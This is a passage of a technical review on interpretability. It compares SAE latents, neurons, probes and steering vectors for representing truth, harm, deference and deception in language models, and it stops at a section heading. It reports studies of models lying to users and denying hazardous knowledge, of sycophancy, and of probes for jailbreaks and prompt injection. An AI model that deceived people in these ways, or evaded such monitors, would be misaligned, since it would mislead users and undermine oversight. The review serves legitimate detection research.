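| 12 | The same, plus false geography | 2 | 1.47 | 0.95 |
| 20 | True and false statements in each topic | 10 | 1.21 | 0.55 |

The largest SAE splits falsity into ten latents, one per topic, although the model still represents it along one direction. This is an example of *feature splitting*. This SAE also has the lowest sparsity penalty, because each statement needs only one latent. Training therefore favors specific latents over general ones when there is room for them, so a large SAE can make a concept with a single core look like a cluster.

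The 12-latent SAE shows *absorption*. On false statements about geography, the latent for false geography activates and the general latent does not. A researcher who looked only at texts that activate the general latent would label it "false statements" and not notice that it misses the ones about geography. Chanin and colleagues studied both effects in *A Is for Absorption* (2024).

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a latent that looks like a case of splitting by language. It detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99, but only 0.64 when the researchers translated the sentences into French. It was most active on English out of the 16 languages they tried, and it did not fire on the French phrase at all.

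An SAE can also use two latents for one direction. Latent activations can't be negative, so a direction on which true statements score +1 and false ones −1 needs one latent for true statements and another for false ones. Sun and colleagues found that most latents that fire on more than 30% of tokens have a partner pointing in almost exactly the opposite direction. Counting latents would count each such pair as two directions instead of one.

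An SAE also misses the part of a model's activations that it fails to reconstruct, which can be large. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing the activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction usually made the model predict text about as badly as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute.

### Single latents and ordinary probes

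Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAE latents on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or whether an athlete plays basketball. They ranked the latents of an SAE for Gemma-2-9B by how much their average activations differed between the two classes, then trained a probe on the top 16 or 128. These probes beat ordinary ones in only 2.2% of cases. On average, they gave no advantage when labels were scarce or partly wrong, or when one class was rare, even though a ready-made list of concepts ought to help most under those conditions.

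Probes improved when they used more latents, and when the SAE let more latents fire at once. The total number of latents in the SAE made little difference. Splitting a concept across several latents may therefore do little harm to a probe that can combine them, but a probe that uses only one latent cannot do this.

A few single latents did well, though not always for the right reason:

| Task | AUROC of one latent | What seems to activate the latent |
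|---|---|---|
| Is the place in Italy? | 0.99 | Italian subjects |
| Did ChatGPT write the text? | 0.82 | Full stops and other punctuation |
| Is the headline from Obama's presidency? | 0.78 | Strings of numbers |
| Is the sentence grammatical? | 0.76 | Ungrammatical text |

The punctuation latent worked because the ChatGPT texts in the dataset more often ended in a full stop. An ordinary probe learned the same shortcut, so the problem is not specific to SAEs, although a readable latent made it easier to notice. A label can also be wrong even when the latent detects the intended concept. For example, an automated description of the Italian latent was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

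The grammar latent is the best argument for using single latents. A panel of three language models labeled 25% of the sentences differently from the dataset, and on those sentences the latent matched the panel's labels much more often than an ordinary probe, which had learned from the faulty labels. But the latent and the probe were about equally accurate over all the sentences, so the latent must have done worse on the sentences with correct labels.

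### Truth beside harm

Tillman and Mossing come closest to comparing truth and harm with one SAE. They trained probes to detect harassment, violence and wrong answers from GPT-4o's activations, using each latent's highest value in the text. About 1,000 latents worked best, but the number made little difference overall. Ten latents gave competitive results on harassment when there were plenty of labelled examples. Tillman and Mossing call this the most extreme case, so violence and wrong answers presumably needed more latents.

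Ten latents out of half a million is few, but still more than one, and harassment is only a small part of harm. The test set also had only 149 harassing passages. With so few, an AUROC of 0.9 would have a standard error of nearly 0.02, so dropping the other 990 latents could have lowered performance without the test detecting it.

The result for wrong answers is weak evidence about how models represent truth. GPT-4o answered each question five times, and Tillman and Mossing kept only the questions it got right every time or wrong every time. The question alone therefore determines the label, so a probe could score perfectly by recognising which questions GPT-4o can't answer, without using any information about whether the answer is true.

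SAE probes beat ordinary probes in most of these tests, unlike in Kantamneni and colleagues' study. Some of the advantage is probably because the SAE probes used the whole text, while the ordinary probes used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues let SAE probes use every token, the SAE probes' win rate rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when ordinary probes could also combine tokens, using learned weights. According to Tillman and Mossing, Smith and colleagues (2025) also found that SAE probes rarely beat the best alternative and did worse on unfamiliar data.

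The most direct evidence on truth comes from Cho and colleagues, who found that no single latent in GPT-2 explained even 6% of the variance in correctness. Shah and colleagues trained their 55 harm probes on attention outputs rather than SAE latents, so their results can't show whether a single latent would be enough to represent harm. The GPT-2 result isn't directly comparable with the ten harassment latents, because the concepts, models, SAEs and scoring methods all differ.

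Nobody seems to have run a fair comparison of truth and harm, which would use minimal pairs for both concepts in one model, at one layer. For each concept, it would compare the best single latent with a full probe on topics not used to select the latent or train the probe, and repeat this with SAEs of several sizes. If a single latent still captured harm as the SAE grew, but none still captured truth, that would be evidence that harm is more compact in this sense.

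### Deception

Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) drew attention to sparse autoencoders as a safety tool by reporting latents for deception, sycophancy and danger in Claude 3 Sonnet. Such a latent can help someone investigating a model decide where to look. A lie detector would also have to fire on every kind of lie, including lies that don't mention deception, and researchers can't establish that a latent does this by reading the texts that activate it most.

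Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested SAEs on actual lies. They trained probes on examples of fabrication, omission and exaggeration, once with Gemma-2-27B's activations and once with 131,072 SAE latents for the same layer. The first two columns of scores give the AUROC of these probes on four other kinds of lie. For the last two columns, they trained a new probe on half of each test set. This probe read the model's state after it answered "No" to a question about whether its last response was deceptive.

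| Lie | Activations | SAE latents | Activations, same kind of lie | SAE latents, same kind of lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading a user about itself, such as whether it is human | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Choosing a wrong answer in a harmful context | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Denying that it has hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

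The close match in the first two columns means little, because most of those probes did no better than guessing. The last two columns are better evidence that the SAE kept most of the information about lying. They don't show that the information is concentrated in a few latents, because the probes could use all of them. Testing probes on only the best one, ten and hundred latents for each kind of lie would show whether it is, and whether different kinds of lie share latents.

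### What readable neurons would change

SAEs became popular because researchers thought neurons responded to too many unrelated things to be studied directly. A *neuron* here is a unit in the part of each layer that processes one token at a time. Like an SAE latent, it adds one fixed vector to the residual stream in proportion to how strongly it activates, but it is part of the model itself. Anthropic (2023) argued that neurons are not natural units for people to understand, citing one in an image model that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

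That view faced growing criticism in 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative values separately and estimates that about 90% of these "poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. According to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of an MIT Technology Review report, Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch.

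Other studies tested parts of the idea. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the specialised parts of a Qwen model, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. Using short written descriptions of neurons, another model could tell passages where a neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons give descriptions as sparse as those from SAEs, before Cammarata's essay appeared in October.

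In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic examined what neurons add to the output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B promotes the word "John" both for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. This neuron looks muddled when judged by the texts that activate it, but its effect on the output is the same in both contexts.

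These findings make neurons a serious alternative to SAE latents for counting features, since researchers don't choose how many neurons a model has. But hundreds of neurons can share the same single function. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of them related to that fact. A model could likewise represent truth or harm with many neurons that are each easy to understand.

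Splitting may also happen inside the model. In Cammarata's image models, a small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one has a separate neuron for each kind. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons language models need on each token to keep the loss from rising by more than 2.9%. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed grew about twentyfold. A larger model might therefore use more neurons for harm even if its activations still had a single harm direction.

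In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap chose individual neurons to detect harmful text, based on what activates them and what they add to the output, without training on labelled examples. These neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than trained classifiers. The classifiers were trained on labels, so the gap doesn't show that harm is spread over many neurons. A more informative test would use the same labels to choose the best neuron in small and large models from one family. If the best neuron's score fell as the models grew while a linear probe stayed accurate, harm would be splitting across neurons as concepts split across latents in a larger SAE.

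## Truth, harm and deference measured by the same method

The dimension counts from separate studies can't be ranked against each other, because the ranking would mostly reflect differences in method. Cho and colleagues counted the dimensions that help a probe for correctness and found two to eight. Shah and colleagues analysed how 55 probe directions for harm lie relative to one another and found a single dimension. The five dimensions for the moral foundations come from a similar analysis after centring.

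The datasets differ just as much. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, checked 14 public safety datasets and found that a classifier that only counts words and short phrases had an AUROC between 0.70 and 1.00 on each. On half of them, a probe in Qwen2.5-7B reached 0.90 with 32 labels. Harm may therefore be easy to detect in such data because of the vocabulary. Truth datasets often swap one city or date for another, so their vocabulary gives fewer clues.

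A fair comparison would use the same models, the same method of constructing examples and the same score for every concept. Two studies from 2026 come close to this, one using steering and the other using probes.

### Five traits under one steering procedure

Robertson and colleagues computed a steering vector for each of their 20 traits, using a procedure that Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in *Persona Vectors* (2025) for traits such as evil, sycophancy and hallucination. A language model is given a written definition of the trait and writes two sets of prompts, one asking for the trait and one asking for its opposite. The steering vector is the average activation over answers to the first set minus the average over answers to the second. The granularity measure uses the same prompts.

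Robertson and colleagues then searched for the best layer and strength for each vector. Another model rated the steered answers to 100 new questions for the trait and for coherence, each on a scale from 0 to 100. The steering score is the highest average of the two ratings. The table gives the steering score and granularity for the five traits closest to this report's concepts. Granularity shows whether a direction changes more between questions than between prompts.

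| Trait | Gemma 3 27B, granularity | Gemma 3 27B, score | Llama 3.3 70B, granularity | Llama 3.3 70B, score | Gemma 2 2B, granularity | Gemma 2 2B, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinating | 0.73 | 91.3 | 1.00 | 84.6 | 0.89 | 72.7 |
| Hedging | 0.83 | 91.3 | 1.05 | 90.3 | 0.90 | 89.1 |
| Moralizing | 0.95 | 91.0 | 1.01 | 86.0 | 0.89 | 86.1 |
| Sycophantic | 0.97 | 84.8 | 1.06 | 67.6 | 1.00 | 64.0 |
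| Evil | 1.02 | 79.8 | 1.19 | 59.9 | 1.18 | 55.3 |

In all three models, hallucinating has the lowest granularity of the five traits and evil the highest. Moralizing, a habit of lecturing people about ethics, weakens this apparent evidence that epistemic traits have more stable directions than value-laden ones. Its granularity is between those of hallucinating and hedging in two of the models, and close to that of sycophantic in Gemma 3 27B. In Gemma 3 27B, the trait closest to hallucinating is a habit of bringing up encryption (0.74), which is neither epistemic nor value-laden.

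The low figure for hallucinating is also a sign of disagreement between prompts. With five prompt pairs, a fifth of the comparisons between different questions use the same prompt pair. If $s$ is the average cosine for those comparisons, $d$ the average when both prompt and question differ, and $\gamma$ the average when only the prompt differs, then

$$\mathcal{G} \approx \frac{\gamma}{0.2\,s + 0.8\,d} .$$

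The value of $s$ cannot exceed 1, and $d$ should not exceed $\gamma$, because changing the question as well as the prompt is unlikely to bring two directions closer together. This limits $\gamma$ to at most about 0.35 at a layer where granularity is 0.73. Different prompts for hallucination gave directions around 70 degrees apart even on the same question.

Robertson and colleagues' own checks support this. In Gemma 3 27B, two of the five prompt pairs for hallucinating gave directions that were inconsistent with the rest. Two pairs also did so in Gemma 2 2B, but only one was the same. Hallucinating therefore has the lowest granularity of the traits but not the most similar directions, although steering with it works well in Gemma 3 27B.

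The steering scores give a more consistent order. Sycophantic and evil come fourth and fifth in every model, but both rankings have explanations unrelated to how the model represents these traits.

The sycophantic vector probably scores lower than those for hedging and moralizing largely because the judge rates very flattering answers as less coherent. When Robertson and colleagues prompted Gemma 3 27B to be sycophantic instead of steering it, its answers scored 95.0 for the trait but only 60.2 for coherence, an average of 77.6. Steering with the vector did better, scoring 84.8.

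Evil has the opposite pattern, as prompting averaged 85.6 and steering reached only 79.8. Granularity cannot explain much of this, because in Llama a habit of mentioning shadows and night has a higher granularity than evil (1.23) but a steering score of 81.7, compared with 59.9 for evil.

Safety training may be the reason, since it teaches models to avoid malicious answers. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) tested how well models play characters ranging from moral paragons to villains. Performance got steadily worse as the characters became less moral, and models with strong safety training did particularly badly. This resistance is only partial, since Gemma 3 27B scored 92.6 for evil when prompted. Resistance could still lower the steering score. It could also raise granularity, because if the model resists on only some questions, the evil direction for those questions will partly represent resistance.

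### Traits and concepts

Even without these problems, a trait would differ from the concept it is named after, because a trait is a way of answering. *Steering at the Source* (2026) defines hallucination as fabricating facts "in order to appear more knowledgeable, confident, or authoritative", nearly the same definition as Robertson and colleagues'. A vector built from this definition could represent a confident style with many invented details. A truth direction, by contrast, has to separate "Chicago is in Canada" from "Toronto is in Canada", which have the same style. The judge also sees only the question and the answer, so it can check the facts only against its own knowledge.

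"Evil" is similarly far from harm. Its definition requires malice and hatred, whereas a person who asks how to print banknotes may have neither.

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, applied nearly the same procedure to 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. Steering improved on prompting most for hallucination (by more than 60 points), power-seeking and sycophancy. These are an epistemic failure, a desire for control and a failure of deference, so the largest gains were not confined to either epistemic or value-laden behaviours.

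That gain is much larger than any Robertson and colleagues found, and part of it may come from incoherent answers, which could easily be mistaken for hallucinations. Bas and Novak's trait score doesn't include coherence, and steering lowered coherence from about 88 to 49 across all behaviours.

*Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) extends the approach to detection. It records activations while a model plays different characters, and finds low-dimensional subspaces for both deception and sycophancy. The first principal component separates harmful characters from harmless ones. The two concepts may therefore look compact partly because of this general contrast, which is not specific to lying or flattery.

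The widest range of concepts is in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, which steers six models on 38 sets of multiple-choice questions. Five sets are about truth and seven about safety. The other 26 include willingness to defer to authorities and a desire to minimise impact on the world. These are nearly all the concepts in this report, but the study gives no steering result for each one. It asks what predicts successful steering, and the best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio,

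$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert^2}{T^{+}+T^{-}},$$

where $\delta$ is the difference in means and $T^{+}$ and $T^{-}$ are the total variances of the two classes. Its correlation with steerability was 0.76 over all models and datasets. The dimension of the set of difference vectors was a poor predictor, with correlations of 0.16 to 0.39. For truth and safety, datasets with more dimensions even tended to steer slightly better.

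Bas and Novak found no relation between how well steering worked and the size of the gap between positive and negative examples (a correlation of −0.05 over their 50 behaviours). The two results are compatible, because a large gap doesn't help if the noise is even larger. They also scored written answers, which, unlike a choice between A and B, can become incoherent under steering.

The same ratio determines how many labels a difference-in-means probe needs, so a concept with a strong signal should be easy to steer and detectable with few labels, however many dimensions it has.

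### Two laws for probe error

Wu and Wei compared truth with harm by training probes on six tasks in 20 base models, using between 32 and a million labels. They built every task from minimal pairs so that vocabulary would not reveal the answer.

| Task | What differs within a pair | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | The answer in a factual statement | The subject and the relation |
| Sycophancy | The claim that a user makes | The assistant's agreement |
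| Policy violation | The policy clause | The content under review |
| Harm | Usually about seven words of a request | As much of the wording as possible |
| Jailbreak | The same part of a harm request | Text that pushes a model to comply |
| Prompt injection | The same part of a harm request | The email, web page or other data around it |

One harm pair consists of a question about which printer makes passable "twenty pound notes" and the same question about "stage money notes". The probe's score is its error, $E = 1-\text{AUROC}$, which is 0.5 for guessing and 0 for a perfect probe.

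The first law describes the error that remains when labels are plentiful. For a model with $N$ billion parameters, this floor is

$$E(N) = A\,N^{-\alpha} .$$

$A$ is the floor for a model with one billion parameters, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the floor falls as models get larger. On the truth task, the floor fell from 0.18 in the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 0.056 in the largest.

The second law describes how the error approaches that floor with $D$ labels:

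$$E(N,D) = E(N) + \big(0.5-E(N)\big)\,\frac{B}{B+D\sqrt{N}} .$$

The fraction is how much of the gap between the error from guessing and the error floor the probe has yet to close. For truth in Qwen2.5-7B, the floor is 0.095. With 10,000 labels, about 11% of the gap remains, so the predicted error is 0.14. Because the fraction depends on the number of labels $D$ and the model size $N$ only through $D\sqrt{N}$, a model four times as large needs half as many labels to reach the same fraction.

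The next table gives Wu and Wei's constants for the Qwen2.5 family, using a probe that reads every layer and scores every token. The floor at 7B follows from the first law. The last two columns show how many labels the probes needed in practice to reach an AUROC of 0.85.

| Task | $A$ | $\alpha$ | $B$ | Floor at 7B | Labels needed, 7B | Labels needed, 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 0.054 | 0.412 | 112 | 0.023 | 330 | 36 |
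| Sycophancy | 0.115 | 0.411 | 1,326 | 0.050 | 1,400 | 440 |
| Prompt injection | 0.093 | 0.189 | 111 | 0.063 | 1,600 | 79 |
| Policy violation | 0.129 | 0.162 | 2,388 | 0.093 | 11,000 | 2,800 |
| Truth | 0.147 | 0.216 | 3,427 | 0.095 | 16,000 | 790 |
| Jailbreak | 0.172 | 0.207 | 2,135 | 0.113 | 61,000 | 1,400 |

Harm needs the fewest labels and has the lowest floor. Doubling the size of the model cuts the floor by about 25% for harm and sycophancy and by 11 to 14% for the other four tasks.

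But the model family can matter as much as the concept. For truth, doubling model size lowers the floor by 24% in Qwen3.5 but only 7% in Ministral-3. $B$ for truth is 3,427 in Qwen2.5 and 404 in Qwen3.5. The Qwen2.5 value falls to about 340 with a simpler probe that reads only the last token at one layer.

The second law fits harm poorly. It predicts an error of 0.025 for Qwen2.5-7B with 10,000 labels, but the actual error didn't fall to 0.05 until the probe had about 19,000. Early labels helped more than the law predicts, and later ones helped less. We would expect this if the probe learns the obvious kinds of harm from a few hundred examples but needs thousands more to learn the less typical ones. The jailbreak task casts doubt on this explanation, because it uses much the same requests and follows the law closely.

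### Why the tasks are hard to compare

In the sycophancy task, the assistant agrees with the user in both halves of every pair, and the label depends only on whether the user's claim is false. A probe can therefore succeed by detecting falsity in the user's message, without using the assistant's reply, so the task does not measure deference.

The task helps show how much the choice of facts matters. Wu and Wei built its pairs from the truth pairs, keeping only the ones a small Qwen model judged correctly, about one in eight. Qwen2.5-7B needed 1,400 labels with these easier facts instead of 16,000, although both tasks are about whether a claim is true. The gap was smaller for the 72B model, which presumably knows more of the obscure facts and needed 440 labels instead of 790.

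Truth probes can't do well on facts the model never learned. Wu and Wei sampled people and things across all levels of fame, so many statements in the truth task are obscure. One example is the statement that the ship HMCS Windflower is operated by the Kentucky State Fair. The floor for truth therefore partly measures what the model knows. The harm probe isn't limited in the same way, because almost any model was trained on enough text to tell banknotes from stage money.

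The truth probe's test was also harder, because its statements were about relations missing from the training data, such as whom someone married. The harm probe was tested on new pairs of the same kinds it was trained on. Probes for truth often transfer poorly to new subjects, so this difference alone could raise the error for truth. Harm pairs also differ by more words than most truth pairs, which gives a probe more information for telling the two sides of a pair apart.

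Label errors affect some tasks more than others. If a random 5% of the test labels are wrong, even a perfect probe has an error of 0.05. The labels for policy violations come from a mixture of human votes, listed categories and language-model judges. If about 6% of them are wrong, that would explain the whole error floor of 0.064 that the first law gives for the 72B model, so the floor may reflect the annotators more than the model.

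A language model wrote the harm pairs, and a later check flagged about 5% of them, mostly because the "harmful" request seemed too mild or unclear. If those requests were harmless, a perfect detector of harm would have an error of about 0.026, but the first law gives an error of only 0.009 for the 72B model. The probe may have learned traces of how the pairs were written, or it may correctly rank mild harm above no harm.

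The three tasks built on harmful requests give the clearest reason not to rank concepts. Qwen2.5-7B needed 330 labels for plain requests, 1,600 for requests hidden in other data and 61,000 for requests inside jailbreaks, a 185-fold range for one concept in one model. Some of the jailbreaks encode the request, so the probe cannot read the deciding words directly. Harm has the lowest floor of the six tasks when measured on plain requests and the highest, above truth, when measured on jailbreaks.

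These constants also all come from base models. Further training as an assistant lowered the error for truth at every size of Qwen2.5, to 60–87% of its previous value, but Wu and Wei did not repeat this test for harm. Assistant training may also change the relation between sycophancy and truth, since Ying and colleagues found that the directions for the two are closer in base models than in chat models.

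### The ordering that survives

In Wu and Wei's results, probes need fewer labels to detect harm in plain requests than to detect false claims, even when the claims are limited to easier facts. This holds at every size of Qwen2.5 and every level of accuracy they report. Harm is therefore easier to detect under these conditions, but that doesn't mean it occupies fewer dimensions.

Steering gives nearly the reverse order. Evil, the trait closest to harm, was the hardest of the five to steer in every model, while hedging and, in the larger models, hallucinating were among the easier ones. The two results may still be consistent, because a malicious way of answering is different from the harmfulness of a request. But given the reversal, neither study can be used as evidence that epistemic concepts in general are more or less compact than value-laden ones.

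Deference can't be ranked reliably in either order, because the sycophancy probes detect false claims and the low steering score for sycophancy seems to come mostly from how the judge rated coherence. Nobody has yet measured the dimensions of truth, harm and deference in one model with a method designed to do so.

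## Whether compact directions detect and steer in new situations

A compact representation doesn't guarantee that a safety tool will work in untested situations, though the hope that it will is why compactness appeals to people who build these tools. A model may represent harm along one direction in one dataset and along a different direction in another, so a probe or steering method built on the first may fail on the second. The direction that detects harm also may not control it, in which case steering along that direction won't change the model's behaviour as intended.

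### Directions that agree where the data vary

Ordinary cosine similarity is a poor way to check whether a concept keeps its direction. In Llama-3.3-70B, it counts all 8,192 dimensions of an activation equally, although Ying and colleagues estimate that their data effectively vary in fewer than 100. A probe's weights in the remaining dimensions are mostly noise, which can hide real agreement between two probes.

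Their alternative, *Mahalanobis cosine similarity*, weights the comparison by the covariance $\Sigma$ of the test activations:

$$\cos_{\Sigma}(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^{\top}\Sigma\, w_B}} .$$

The numerator is the covariance between the two probes' scores on the test data, and the square roots are the standard deviations of those scores. The similarity is therefore the correlation between the scores, and dimensions in which the test data don't vary have no effect on it.

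An example with two numbers per activation shows the difference. For geography statements, the first number is 1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false, while the second varies slightly for unrelated reasons. For chemistry statements, the second number tracks truth and the first varies slightly. A probe trained on geography has weights (1, −1) and one trained on chemistry has weights (1, 1), because each has an accidental weight on the number that hardly varies in its training data.

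| Test statements | Variance of the two numbers | Ordinary cosine | Mahalanobis similarity | AUROC, geography probe | AUROC, chemistry probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | 1 and 0.01 | 0 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Chemistry | 0.01 and 1 | 0 | −0.98 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Truth takes up one dimension in each subject, and each probe classifies its own subject perfectly. But the geography probe ranks every false chemistry statement above every true one, because it gives the second number a weight of −1, and that number varies in chemistry but not in geography. Conversely, a concept spread over ten dimensions transfers perfectly if the next dataset varies along the same ten in the same way. Transfer therefore depends on whether the directions match where the new data vary, not on how many dimensions each dataset needs.

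In Ying and colleagues' tests, Mahalanobis similarity predicted how well a probe would transfer with an $R^2$ of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for ordinary cosine similarity. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) reports the same pattern in three models and 24 datasets, some unrelated to truth. Mahalanobis similarity had an $R^2$ of at least 0.93 in every condition, while the $R^2$ for ordinary cosine similarity fell as low as 0.06.

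They also explain why the fit is so close. Let $s$ be the gap between a probe's average scores for the two classes, divided by the spread of scores within a class. If the classes are equally large, the scores follow bell curves, and the probe trained on the target data separates it almost perfectly, then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt 2}\right), \qquad \cos_\Sigma \approx \frac{s}{\sqrt{4+s^2}} ,$$

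where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Both quantities rise with $s$ and then level off at similar rates. At $s=1$ they are 0.76 and 0.45, and at $s=2$ they are 0.92 and 0.71, so plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line.

The prediction also looks less impressive because the similarity formula, $s/\sqrt{4+s^2}$, is exactly the correlation between a probe's scores and the true labels. Mahalanobis similarity and AUROC therefore both measure how well the same probe sorts the same data, so we should expect them to agree. Computing the similarity requires labelled target data, and anyone with that data could measure the AUROC directly. The result therefore helps explain why some probes transfer, but it can't be used to predict how well a probe will work on a new kind of lie. The fit is also looser when the reference direction is a difference in means ($R^2$ of 0.79).

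### A general truth direction that steers badly

Even a direction that detects a concept everywhere may not control it. Ying and colleagues tested this by steering Llama-3.1-8B with the general and specific truth directions from their staged erasure. They took 1,024 factual questions and paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name. Directions specific to one kind of data raised the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 5% on average (0.05 in log odds), and the general direction lowered them by about 7% (0.07 in log odds).

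Ying and colleagues suggest that the questions favoured the specific directions because most of these came from factual datasets, whereas the general direction also contains whatever marks sycophantic lies. Steering along the direction specific to sycophancy did even more damage than steering along the general one, which fits this explanation. They also suggest that the general direction may be only a sum of specific ones, and that the model may use the specific directions but not their sum.

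The experiment covers only one model, one layer and one kind of question, which is too narrow to show that general truth directions are useless for steering. A direction that helped a little with facts, fiction and flattery could easily do worse than a specific one on a test of facts alone. The specific directions also did little to correct mistakes. They had almost no effect where the model preferred the wrong answer, and the largest effect (about 0.10) where it was already confident in the right one.

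### The best probe and the best push

All the directions in that test came from trained probes, which may be the wrong source for a steering direction. Marks and Tegmark noted that a probe can classify well by tilting away from the difference in means to cancel signals unrelated to truth. Steering along the tilted direction then puts part of the push into those signals.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured what this tilt costs. They used a family of directions that runs from a fully tilted probe to the difference in means $\Delta\mu$:

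$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W+\lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu .$$

Here $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance of activations within a class and $I$ is the identity matrix. A small $\lambda$ gives a strong tilt, and a very large one gives the difference in means. Sadeghi and Becker tried 13 values of $\lambda$ in a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model, for truthfulness and positive sentiment. On TruthfulQA, they measured the steering effect as the change in the model's preference for the true answer over the best false one. Because stronger steering has larger effects of every kind, they compared directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount.

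The best truth probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.97 but steered only 21 to 64% as strongly as the difference-in-means direction. In 59 of 60 cases (ten layers, three models and both concepts), the best steering direction was at least as close to the difference in means as the best probe was.

The order is more reliable than the size of the gap. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference in means, and a direction between the two steered 27 to 56% better. But the probe and the steering had used different texts, and when Sadeghi and Becker used the same texts for both, the in-between direction's advantage disappeared in two of the three models. For truth in Gemma, matching the texts weakened the difference in means so much that a direction near the best probe steered 1.3 times as strongly.

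Detection also transferred to another model better than steering did. Sadeghi and Becker fitted a linear map between two models' activations on neutral text and used it to transfer directions from one model to the other. The probes kept 81 to 91% of their advantage over guessing, measured by AUROC, while the difference-in-means directions kept 44 to 93% of their steering effect. Part of this contrast arises because AUROC changes little near its maximum. On a scale with no maximum, the probes kept 65 to 79%.

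Steering with the difference in means does not always work, though. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked Gemma 2 2B about real things and invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia". The difference in means separated the two perfectly (AUROC 1.000), but steering with it made the model refuse less often and fabricate more. For another behaviour, wrapping output in code formatting, a single direction both detected the behaviour and stopped it every time. The angle between the detecting and controlling directions did not indicate which behaviours could be steered.

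### Why the same push works in one context and fails in another

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, offer an account of when a push works. Let $v$ be the push, $J$ the matrix that converts it into changes in the scores of all possible next tokens, and $p$ the model's current probabilities for those tokens. Let $r$ be a list with a 1 for each token that expresses the concept and a 0 for every other token. For a small push, the total probability of the concept's tokens changes by about

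$$\underbrace{\sigma_p(Jv)}_{\text{capacity}}\;\times\;\underbrace{\sigma_p(r)}_{\text{responsiveness}}\;\times\;\underbrace{\text{Corr}_p(r,\,Jv)}_{\text{alignment}} ,$$

where $\sigma_p$ and $\text{Corr}_p$ are the standard deviation and correlation over tokens, weighted by $p$.

Capacity is how much the push changes the output overall. Responsiveness is $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, where $q$ is the total probability the model already gives the concept's tokens. It is 0.5 when $q$ is one half but about 0.03 when $q$ is one in a thousand. Alignment is whether the push favours the concept's tokens over other tokens. A probe's accuracy measures none of these, because they depend on what the rest of the model does with the activation.

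Shafran and Geva steered four models with difference-in-means directions for 50 concepts, such as expressions of trust and geographic locations, in 16,000 texts. They compared cases in which capacity, responsiveness and alignment were all in the top quarter with cases in which one of them was in the bottom quarter. Low capacity cut the effect by 84% and low responsiveness cut it by 95%, while low alignment made steering suppress the concept it was meant to promote. The formula already implies that a small factor gives a small effect, but the experiment also shows that the approximation holds for real interventions and that the factors vary enough between contexts to determine whether steering works.

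Shafran and Geva's findings about context weaken the argument from compactness the most. In any one context, the output was sensitive to only a few dozen dimensions (a median of 23 to 47, depending on the model), or about 1% of the residual stream, but those dimensions changed with the context. In most of the models, the best directions for promoting the same concept in two different contexts had a cosine below 0.2. A direction taken from one context had at most 40% of the alignment of the best direction in another. So even if a concept has a best direction in each context, there may be no direction that works well in all of them.

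These figures may not apply to truth. Shafran and Geva identify a concept by its vocabulary, but truth has no fixed vocabulary, because the word that makes an answer true is different for each question.

They also tried to balance detection and steering by training probes restricted to the 128 dimensions with the highest capacity. Accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%, while the median steering score rose by between 17% and 118%, depending on the model. The restricted probes often did no better than the difference in means, so undoing the tilt may account for much of the gain.

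Responsiveness may also explain why steering rarely fixes a model's confident mistakes. When Sadeghi and Becker steered their three models towards "unknown" on trivia questions, the models declined to answer 18 to 44 percentage points more of the questions on which their wrong answers had varied, but only 2 to 5 points more of those on which they had repeated the same wrong answer. Ying and colleagues' truth directions also had almost no effect when the model preferred the wrong answer. Steering of this strength seems mostly to promote outputs the model was already close to producing.

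### What training on varied data leaves out

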